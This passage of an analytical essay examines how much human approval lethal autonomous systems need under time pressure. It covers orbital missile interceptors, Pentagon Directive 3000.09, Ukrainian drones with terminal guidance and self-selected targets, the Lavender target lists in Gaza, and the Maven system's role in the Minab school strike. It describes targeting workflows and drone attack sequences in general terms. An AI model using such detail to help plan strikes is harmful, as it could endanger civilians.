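Thirty seconds of human judgement would therefore more than double the size of the constellation. This crude model understates how many more interceptors each second of delay requires, because it assumes that an interceptor moves at full speed from the start, while a real one needs time to accelerate. If *T* is 120 seconds, the same thirty-second delay requires 78% more interceptors instead of 125%.

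Orbiting interceptors can thus wait for human approval, but the delay is expensive because it requires more of them. A ten-second check of a missile's track requires the same number of extra interceptors whether software or a person does it, and sensors that settle on a track ten seconds sooner offset that increase. This calculation applies only to interceptions early in the flight. A long-range ballistic missile spends most of its journey coasting through space, where a defender has minutes to respond.

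### Directive 3000.09

Since 2012 the Pentagon has had a policy on weapons that fire by themselves, DoD Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) sets out the directive's three categories. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, which is roughly a human in the loop. An operator-supervised weapon selects and engages targets while a person watches and can step in, which is a human on the loop. An autonomous weapon needs no further intervention once someone has activated it.

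All three must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has no agreed definition, and American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances, including the time available. The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that policy required a human to authorise every engagement, but CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong".

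The main control on many autonomous weapons is senior review. Top officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding, but the Pentagon can waive either or both reviews "in cases of urgent military need" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the defence secretary to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

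Some weapons are exempt from senior review. According to DefenseScoop (2023), one exemption covers operator-supervised systems that intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on installations and the people in them, provided the systems target objects, not people. Another covers the defence of crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles. An older version of the Department of Defense directive already allowed supervised systems to select and engage targets for this kind of local defence, as Patriot does in its automatic mode.

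The Pentagon's own policy covers one of Michael's scenarios, the drone swarm, almost word for word. He describes soldiers asleep on a base, hundreds of drones and a laser that shoots them down. The policy allows such a laser without special review if someone on duty can switch it off.

The missile scenario fits the exemption less well. The exemption refers to installations, and a constellation that protects a continent from orbit is hard to describe as defending an installation. An orbital system that nobody supervised would fall outside the exemption in any case. But it would then need a senior review or a waiver, which would happen years before any attack and take none of the ninety seconds.

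The Pentagon did not need to change its weapons policy to get what Michael described. But the directive doesn't bind Anthropic, and the company's ban on autonomous weapons could have been stricter than the military's rules. The two sides could have resolved any difference by copying the directive's exemption into the contract and adding homeland missile defence. If the spokesman's account of the drafts is right, Anthropic had already offered something close to this.

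### The revision ordered in 2026

In June 2026, Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). On the soldier's approval, he asked only that the new directive respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's general aims, such as faster adoption and reliable, controllable systems. He was much more specific about vendors. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, note that people largely read these vendor requirements as a response to the fight with Anthropic.

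The deadline passed in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new version, so outsiders can't tell what it changes or whether it affects the exemption. In July, Just Security called for a clearer definition of "specific target group". If an operator approves an attack on a formation of tanks and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive, it isn't clear whether the approval still covers each tank.

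Bloomberg obtained Pentagon targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 and reported on it in a story NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine foresees AI that "initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, because the doctrine passage comes from a chapter on the future and the official's reply describes only present practice.

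### Should it fire by itself?

Michael's case for letting the machine fire is strongest here, because the task is narrow, the target is an object, and there are no bystanders in orbit. "You're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you," he said on the podcast. He also pointed out that an operator may not be able to tell by eye what the interceptor is chasing. If so, a person with ten seconds and the same sensor data would probably catch almost none of the machine's mistakes, while the delay could let a missile destroy a city, so the review wouldn't be worth having.

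Anthropic objects that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". That objection should also apply to interceptors, but the company says it was willing to allow them. Presumably it thought a mistaken shot would do less harm in space than in a street, which is also Michael's argument.

Decoys make missile defence harder, but they are a poor reason to require human approval. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive itself lists decoys, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure. Michael wants AI to sort warheads from decoys, and a person looking at the same tracks would hardly do better. But missiles generally release decoys after their engines burn out, when the defender has minutes. Michael's problems of too little time and too many objects therefore mostly arise at different stages of the flight, and there is more time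 for a person to be involved when the judgement is harder.

Escalation is a more serious worry than the danger to bystanders, which is all that "it's in space" addresses. An interceptor that hits a rocket in its first minutes destroys it over or near the country that launched it, and the rocket may be carrying a satellite or a crew. If the sensors watch 300 peaceful launches a year and the software mistakes one in 10,000 for an attack, the system would fire on a peaceful launch about once every 33 years. No country has ever fired an intercontinental missile at the United States, and in peacetime every shot the system took would be a mistake that could start a war.

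A person could help distinguish a satellite launch from an attack without using any of the ninety seconds, because the distinguishing information, such as an announced launch window or the absence of any crisis, is often known hours beforehand. Commanders could keep the system from firing in normal times, exclude announced launches, and arm it on warning, which would authorise it to fire for a limited period. The drawback is that the system would be unarmed if an attack came without warning. Commanders would also need an arming order that nobody could mistake for an order to fire, since the 2003 order to ready the Patriot launchers seems to have also acted as an order to fire.

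When no one approves each shot, safety depends on testing beforehand and monitoring afterwards, and the Pentagon is short of people for that work. Congress's audit office surveyed officials on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, and officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the department's responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

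## Drones in Ukraine that lose contact with their operators

The Patriot crews in 2003 had about a minute to refuse a shot, but a Ukrainian drone pilot often loses that chance because the radio link fails before the drone reaches its target. Faster approval wouldn't help, since the drone can't receive the pilot's commands once the link fails.

Many of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) models, small aircraft that a pilot steers by onboard video and crashes into the target. Kateryna Bondar, who interviewed officers and manufacturers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* in 2025, describes several ways pilots lose the radio link. Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones, and hills and buildings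 block the signal. Even when the link works, the video can lag by two or three seconds, and a drone flying at 25 metres a second travels 50 to 75 metres in that time.

The Hornet, a longer-range attack drone, communicates through a Starlink satellite terminal. A former drone operator told Business Insider that steep dives sometimes break the connection, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*.

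### From lock to impact

*Terminal guidance* is software that flies the last part of an attack towards a target that a person has picked. CSIS describes two such systems, VGI-9 and a $50 to $100 module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Together they give a fair picture of the sequence:

1. The pilot flies the drone towards the target area while the screen shows the strength of the signal. If jamming starts on the way, VGI-9 can hold the drone's height, speed and direction until it comes out on the other side.
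2. The pilot looks for a target on the video, part of which appears enlarged.
3. The pilot flips a switch. The Fourth Law's software draws a red square around the target and takes over the flying.
4. One algorithm follows the target across the camera image while another steers. A neural network keeps correcting the target's outline as it moves.
5. As long as the link lasts, a VGI-9 pilot can adjust the aim slightly. When the link drops, the drone completes the attack alone.

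A human is in the loop until step 3. After that, the pilot can barely supervise or intervene, and can do neither once the link drops. The weapon would still count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, because an operator selected the target.

The approval covers what the pilot saw when the drone locked on to the target. According to CSIS, developers have extended the range of target recognition in combat from 300 metres to about a kilometre. This lets the drone lock on before it enters the jamming, but at an assumed speed of 25 metres a second, it also increases the time between lock and impact from 12 seconds to about 40. In 40 seconds, a person on foot can walk 60 metres. Soldiers could abandon the targeted vehicle or surrender, a civilian car could pull up beside it, or the software could lose the vehicle behind smoke and pick up another one.

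The Latvian company Origin Robotics supplies Ukraine with the Blaze, a drone that hunts other drones and self-destructs instead of attacking if it loses its link, UNIAN reports. This destroys the interceptor and perhaps lets the target through, which may be acceptable over a city but harder to justify when the target is a tank in an empty field.

Ukraine also flies drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. StrategyPage's *Winning* puts them at 32% of Ukrainian drones and 24% of Russian ones. The pilot can in principle steer until impact, but the cable, though many kilometres long, is too short for a drone that flies more than 100 kilometres behind the front.

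### Claimed hit rates

Terminal guidance raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to CSIS. These figures come from interviews, not trials. People in several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but the companies sell the equipment. The success rate without terminal guidance also depends on the pilot. Frontline operators said that missions with small, cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10–15% of the time, while highly skilled pilots usually manage 30–50%. A strike counts as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", so a drone that reaches a tank may not destroy it.

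Kirichenko (2025) reports a smaller improvement, from 30–50% to around 80%. His starting range matches CSIS's range for skilled pilots, which may explain much of the difference.

The figures from 2026 are no more reliable. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* cites a success rate above 80% for the Hornet, from a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones. The channel would have difficulty counting Hornets that crashed unseen, though it may know the hardware well. RSIS (2026) reports 130 analyst-assessed strikes by intermediate-range drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026, and DroneXL (2026) reports 819,737 video-confirmed Ukrainian drone strikes in 2025. These counts don't give a hit rate because they leave out the number of drones launched.

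No published trial seems to compare the same pilots on the same kind of mission with and without the software. Units may also save their guided drones for better targets or weather, which would make the software look more effective than it is.

If each drone has the same independent chance *p* of hitting, a unit needs 1/*p* drones per hit on average. The example below assumes a $400 drone, about the lowest price for a one-way attack drone, and a $75 guidance module:

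| | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pilot, no guidance | 15% | 6.7 | $2,667 | 15 |
| Skilled pilot, no guidance | 40% | 2.5 | $1,000 | 5 |
| With guidance | 75% | 1.3 | $633 | 2 |

For an ordinary pilot, the module pays for itself once it raises the hit rate from 15% to 17.8%, so it would be worth buying even if the claimed rates were badly exaggerated. The last column is probably too optimistic for unguided drones, because a jammer that stops the first drone is likely to stop the next four.

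In the strikes that CSIS describes, a person picks the target whether or not the drone has terminal guidance. The improvement comes from letting the drone steer, so it does not show what Ukraine would gain by also letting the drone choose the target. Approval before the lock delays the strike only by the time the pilot spends looking at the screen.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, only about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it contracted for that year. Trench Art dates large-scale use to 2025 for FPV drones and to 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones.

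### Pilots, people and 12,000 targets a week

Operators and commanders have other reasons for wanting more autonomy. Russia hunts drone pilots, and one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its pilots in a week, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The article also says frontline units are at 50–60% of their authorised strength.

These are good reasons to move pilots away from the front and give each of them more drones, but weaker reasons to remove approval. As a first step, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, wanted operators to control drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect them while they still chose the targets. In Focus.ua's *Тотальная война дронов*, the drone maker Frontline Robotics recalls soldiers asking how one person could run several robots. The company responded with a drone that flies to an area and back almost at the press of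 a button.

РБК-Україна's *Українські дрони отримали режим "Термінатор"* describes ALITA, a planned air defence system in which two people would run 64 interceptor drones. The drones would launch automatically but wait for an operator's final command before destroying a target. The developer expects the system to need 70–80% fewer people. If that holds up in use, militaries can get most of the staff savings from automation and still keep the approval step.

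The volume of targets is a harder problem. Avengers, a Ukrainian system that searches video from drones and cameras, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, which people then check. One person working 60 hours a week would have 18 seconds for each. Spending three minutes on each would take ten people working the same hours. An army can find ten people, and it only needs to check the targets it has the ammunition to strike. The Cipher Brief's greater concern is that exhausted analysts will approve whatever the software shows them. Extra staff alone would not cure this automation bias.

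Waiting for approval does the most harm when many drones attack at once. The article argues that more people may die in such an attack if a person has to approve every interception than if a supervised system fires under rules set beforehand. It says that Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to work without approval for each shot. People authorise it in advance to attack flying objects, much as they authorise Patriot's automatic mode to attack missiles. This design is hard to reconcile with the Ukrainian rules reported by РБК-Україна, which require a person to give the final command even against an attack drone.

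### Why developers keep a person in the decision

Bohdan Sas, co-founder of the Ukrainian company Buntar Aerospace, told Business Insider that locking on to a marked object and homing in on it are "relatively easy" to automate. Finding the right object is much harder. CSIS lists decoys, camouflage, bad weather and dense cities among the things that confuse recognition software, but also reports that AI spots decoys that people miss. Both are plausible, because the software can recognize a disguise it has seen in training better than a person can, yet fail on a new one. Developers keep retraining it for this reason.

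Correctly recognizing a target may not be enough to determine whether it is military. ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, can label infantry, tanks, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. But soldiers also travel in ordinary vehicles, and you can't tell who is inside from the label "minivan". This matters at scale because about 62,000 of Ukraine's confirmed strikes in 2025 were on light vehicles.

In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes the software as comparing camera images with stored examples, without understanding the situation as an operator does. A pilot may know, for example, that a friendly unit moved into a village an hour ago, which the image doesn't show. Another expert in the article warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could turn the drone into a threat to Ukrainian troops or civilians.

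The pilot is not necessarily a good check, however. FPV drones often send grainy analogue video, and a camouflaged gun that fools the software may fool a tired pilot too. Nobody appears to have measured how many wrong targets pilots reject. Pilots probably have a larger advantage over the software when judging what is happening around a target than when recognising its shape.

РБК-Україна reports that Ukraine's government bans AI from making the final decision to strike. In 24tv.ua's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*, a major in a drone unit says his soldiers use drones that lock on to a target and guide themselves over the last metres, but none that select their own targets.

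### Drones that choose their own targets

Ukraine has reportedly broken with this practice at least once. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who heads the company developing ALITA, told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar roughly two years earlier. Ten quadcopters with no video link flew three to five kilometres to a set area, then switched to a "Terminator" mode meant to find and attack anything there. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying that piloted drones later found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

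The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one man in the drone business, there is no footage of the attack, and another weapon could have killed the people whose bodies were found. Even if the drones killed all of them, three targets for ten drones would be well below the hit rates claimed for terminal guidance. Ukraine did not adopt the system, and РБК-Україна lists the risks of friendly fire and of hitting civilian sites among the reasons.

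The evidence on Russian drones is somewhat better. On 6 July 2026, a drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports on a New York Times investigation in which Ukrainian officers and specialists concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station, where it chose its own target. Its software had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded beside it.

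The drones that investigators examined had no antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that this alone could mean they were flying a programmed route. The stronger evidence is an unencrypted computer module containing images of the terrain and code that listed what to attack. Some of the hardware came from drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and all the analysis came from Ukraine, which is a party to the war. Bondar said the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings are confirmed.

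Human approval of the final target might not have saved anyone in Zaporizhzhia. Before the launch, people had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, and the drone hit the wrong thing because it flew badly. A pilot with a working link might still have steered around the building or called off the attack.

It is unclear how many such drones Russia uses. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reports that three days before the strike, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash claimed Russia was using large numbers of an autonomous version of its Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia. Bondar found no full autonomy on the battlefield in early 2025 but has since reported that Russia has likely deployed a fully autonomous system in combat, according to The AI Policy Podcast's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*.

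Accounts of Ukraine's own Hornet also conflict. The former operator who spoke to Business Insider said all the systems now in the field keep a human in the loop to a large degree. But Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (cited in Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). His account does not make clear whether an operator confirms each target over Starlink before the drone dives. If nobody does, Ukraine is already using large numbers of drones that choose their own targets, despite its ban.

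## AI target lists in Gaza and Iran

Patriot crews and drone pilots decide whether to fire on something they are already tracking. In a bombing campaign, staff choose most targets days, weeks or even years before anyone fires, so approving any one of them is rarely urgent. The pressure comes from the number of targets, because software can now propose people and buildings to attack faster than analysts can check them.

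### Lavender

In April 2024, the news site +972 Magazine published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war described it to him. Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked up to 37,000 people as potential targets, and the total changed with the army's cut-off score.

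Intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. After that, according to the officers, the army let them act on the list without looking into why the software had picked someone. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name and felt he contributed nothing except a stamp of approval. For suspected junior militants, officers mostly just confirmed that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The software was known to misidentify police and civil defence workers, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

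The Israeli army rejected this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Both sides agree that Lavender exists and that people approved the targets, but they disagree about what analysts did when they received a name. Review logs could settle this, but the army has not published any.

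### The price of five minutes

If the officers were right about the 20 seconds, we can calculate how much more time a longer review would have taken. The table is calculated as if someone reviewed all 37,000 names. The real number was almost certainly lower, so the totals are upper bounds.

| Time per name | Total hours | People needed, at eight hours a day for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 1 |
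| 5 minutes | 3,083 | 13 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 | 154 |
| 8 hours | 296,000 | 1,233 |

Lengthening the review of each name from 20 seconds to five minutes would have required about twelve more people for a month, in an army that had just called up some 300,000 reservists. If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained 3,700 people who should not have been on it. If the longer review had caught only one in ten of those errors, it would have taken 370 people off the list and required just under eight hours of extra work for each. That figure excludes their families and neighbours. The officers told +972 that the army often bombed these men at home and accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant.

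The army had the staff time to spend five more minutes reviewing each name. The claim that it lacked the time is more plausible for an hour per name and convincing for a full day, especially since few analysts read Arabic and know the armed groups. Whether a man is a militant doesn't depend on where he is that night, so analysts could have settled it before anyone started tracking him. Only the check on who else was in the house had to wait until the last few minutes, when a slow review might give him time to leave.

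A weakness of this calculation is that five minutes might not have helped. An officer who only checks that the target is a man will not catch any man who was listed by mistake, however long he takes. To find out that a phone has changed hands, he needs other intelligence and a reason to look for it.

### Time pressure and bad advice

Researchers have tested whether people are more likely to follow wrong advice from software when they have less time, though not with real target lists. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction of whether a student would pass a course, then had 10 to 25 seconds to make their own. When the AI was wrong, people with more time agreed with it less often. They could also see the student's details, so they could use the extra time to form their own view.

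Experts can show automation bias too. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images. The AI improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases its wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors more severe. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Swaroop, Buçinca, Gajos and colleagues gave people logic puzzles and found that those who tended to over-rely on the AI used its help differently from the others.

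A 2024 experiment came closer to a military decision, although it did not compare deadlines. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill*, Holbrook, Holman, Clingo and colleagues briefly showed people images, asked them to tell enemies from civilians, and then gave them a robot's answer. The robot's answers contradicted theirs at random, but people still changed their answers in most of those cases and did substantially worse as a result.

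None of this evidence shows how many errors an Israeli officer would catch in 20 seconds or in five minutes. Extra time probably helps, but mainly when the reviewer can check the machine's answer against other information. In the robot experiment, the images had already disappeared, so people could compare the advice only with their fading memory of them.

### How a building becomes a target in Maven

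The US military had much more time to check the buildings it bombed in Iran in 2026. It planned many of those strikes in the Maven Smart System, software made by the data company Palantir. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with Google as an early partner. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir replaced it.

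Maven's core functions are generating targets, matching weapons to them and assessing the damage after a strike, according to Defense One (2026). It draws on more than 150 data sources, Bloomberg reports in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It also uses language models to scan and summarise documents. One of these models was Claude, whose maker was in a contract dispute with the Pentagon when the war began.

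The military calls the path from first information to launch the *kill chain*. The sequence below shows roughly how it works for a building that the US identified years ago. It combines reporting by Bloomberg and CNN with former officers' accounts in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

| Step | What happens | Where a person approves |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Analysts describe the site in the military's main target database | Nobody approves a strike yet, but every later step relies on this record |
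| List | Planners bring the site into Maven, which combines the data and helps to rank it | A senior officer must approve any site whose record carries an out-of-date warning |
| Legal review | Military lawyers examine the list | Lawyers can object to a target |
| Vetting | Officials look at new images and at any disagreement over what the site is | Only if the commander asks for this step |
| Last look | Reviewers go over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Reviewers can hold a target and have software compare old and new images |
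| Weapon | Maven matches munitions to the target | Planners settle the choice |
| Strike | A crew launches the missile | A commander decides whether and when |

People can therefore review a site five or six times. This meets any definition of a human in the loop, and is far more review than anyone has described for the junior militants Lavender flagged.

### One target every 86 seconds

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The strikes came 86 seconds apart on average, but nobody had to judge a target in that time. Albergotti writes that Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the military has built up over decades, so people had looked at many of these sites long before the strikes.

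It is less clear how long the final checks took. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, reports that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days because talks with Iran had collapsed shortly before.

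If the review had lasted three days, one person working eight hours a day would have had 86 seconds per target, and ten people dividing the targets would have had more than 14 minutes for each. Centcom's team for preventing civilian harm had recently been cut from ten people to one. According to ProPublica, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of these teams across the Pentagon, and the administration had also lowered the level of authority needed to approve lethal force.

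Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, said that AI helps his staff sift vast amounts of information quickly and that humans make the final decisions on what to attack and when. No report of the campaign contradicts him. But witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may still not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Cooper's statement does not cover what the people deciding know about a target, which mattered a great deal for one building on the first day's list.

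### The school in Minab

On 28 February, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base, on land that once belonged to it.

Reports of the death toll vary. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. A UN mission put the total at 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

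The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and Trump has said that nobody may ever be able to tell what happened. But in March, people briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that Centcom officers had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon had not published its full investigation by late October. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have an interest in blaming the software, the commanders or the analysts.

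Their accounts agree that the main error was in the database, which still listed the school as an IRGC facility. Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside the military compound, but by 2016 a fence separated it from the base and it had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch.

At least one analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in an intelligence tool that had no link to the main target database, according to Bloomberg's earlier report in the Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Analysts reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the database.

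That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people to type in updates. In 2020 Congress's audit office called its deficiencies long-standing. Its more automated successor, MARS, is years behind schedule. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, also blames a shortage of people. He told Bloomberg that targeting had declined as a career while the military focused on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find anyone for the jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

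### Why the last approval could not catch it

When a commander approved the strike, the evidence that the building was a school was in a tool he probably never saw. His staff had told him the building was an IRGC site, and officials familiar with the investigation said confidence in that label stayed high throughout the chain. A commander given another hour with the same file would most likely still have approved the strike.

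Adding reviewers helps only if their mistakes are independent. If five people each catch 60% of wrong targets, and each judges independently from different evidence, only about one wrong target in a hundred gets past all of them (0.4⁵). If all five work from the same wrong record, the last four add almost nothing. Something similar may have happened in 2003, when a second Patriot battery seemed to confirm a missile that did not exist.

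A better time to stop the strike was before the site joined the target list. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were badly out of date and needed checking. These records needed a senior officer's approval before the site could be added to the list, according to the Romanian channel Antena 3 CNN's account of the report. Senior commanders approved some of them despite the warnings. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

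If this is right, the military had an approval step where it could have helped, but the people responsible approved the records with little scrutiny to save time. This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account of high confidence throughout. Possibly the later reviewers saw the label but not the warning, or an officer's approval made the warning seem resolved.

The commanders had a real problem, because analysts were trying to update records for thousands of sites and a proper update is slow. When the agencies began updating several thousand targets in North Korea in 2017, the critical ones alone took more than a year. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that in 2026 the agencies started with missile sites, aircraft and other targets that could hurt US forces. That left fixed sites like the one in Minab largely unverified.

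Checking the dangerous targets first was sensible, but it didn't require keeping the unchecked ones on the list. There is plenty of time to check a fixed building, since it will still be there tomorrow. Waiting meant that one naval compound out of 1,000 targets might not be hit on the first day. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which is a good reason to strike a missile launcher quickly but a weaker reason to rush a strike on a building whose record was ten years old.

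Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, says in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* that the United States chose when to begin the strikes and was working through targets it had prepared in advance, whereas troops in combat may have to respond without time to plan.

A quick check might also have been enough. The primary school appeared in Iranian business listings, according to a Reuters report that Albergotti cites, so a five-minute internet search would probably have found it. Searching for each of 1,000 targets this way would take 83 hours, or about one working day for ten people. The searches would not have replaced the full update, and they would have missed any site without a public trace.

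Centcom could also have used the optional vetting step. One former intelligence official told Bloomberg it would be "unthinkable" to skip that step before the opening day of a campaign. Centcom did vet targets before the war, but it is unclear whether the school went through this process. The civilian-harm team did not review the site. Its review was also optional, and Bloomberg's sources could not say whether it would have raised questions.

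Final approval of a strike is not enough to satisfy the law, which requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not (Human Rights Watch, 2026). The UN investigators concluded that the US had failed in this duty and that the failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

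### What part AI played

Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that the site entered Maven with its old label, along with other potential targets, and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir says that finding gaps in the intelligence is not its job and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

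A reviewer who believes the software has already checked the age of the data has less reason to check it again. This is an unusual kind of automation bias, because the staff were trusting a check that Maven apparently did not make. The software could have made them less careful even if Palantir is right that it worked as designed.

It isn't clear whether Maven's ranking moved the site up the list or whether planners would have chosen it anyway. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which language models summarise documents and are still a long way from making targeting decisions. Neither account establishes that a language model handled the record on the school.

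Albergotti's sources blame people for the mistake, and he argues that AI probably wouldn't have made it, because software can compare satellite images or search the web far faster than an analyst. That may be true of software set up for the job. Reviewers could already request a computer comparison of old and new images, but only for targets that looked odd to them, and it is unclear whether anyone requested one here.

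Another reason for caution is that, in 2024 Pentagon figures reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. The software may well have improved since. The figures also measure how well Maven recognizes objects, whereas in Minab the building was easy to see and the mistake was about its use.

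### The Somalia study

One disaster can't show whether Maven makes US strikes more or less dangerous for civilians overall. The most direct attempt to find out is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian casualties. It reports that civilian harm from US operations in Somalia increased as the military introduced AI, and finds no evidence that the AI reduced it.

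According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the military brought Maven's algorithms to the Baledogle air base in Somalia in December 2017, after training them on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. The study relies on that date to compare the periods before and after the algorithms arrived, in a place where the US had been attacking insurgents for more than a decade.

At about the same time, in March 2017, Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes rose sharply. Both changes could have increased civilian harm even if Maven had no effect or helped a little. The Pentagon also keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't compare them with the rest. And casualty counts depend on local reporting, which is limited in areas that al-Shabaab controls. The study is therefore decent evidence against Maven having made strikes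 visibly safer, but weak evidence that Maven caused the increase in civilian harm.

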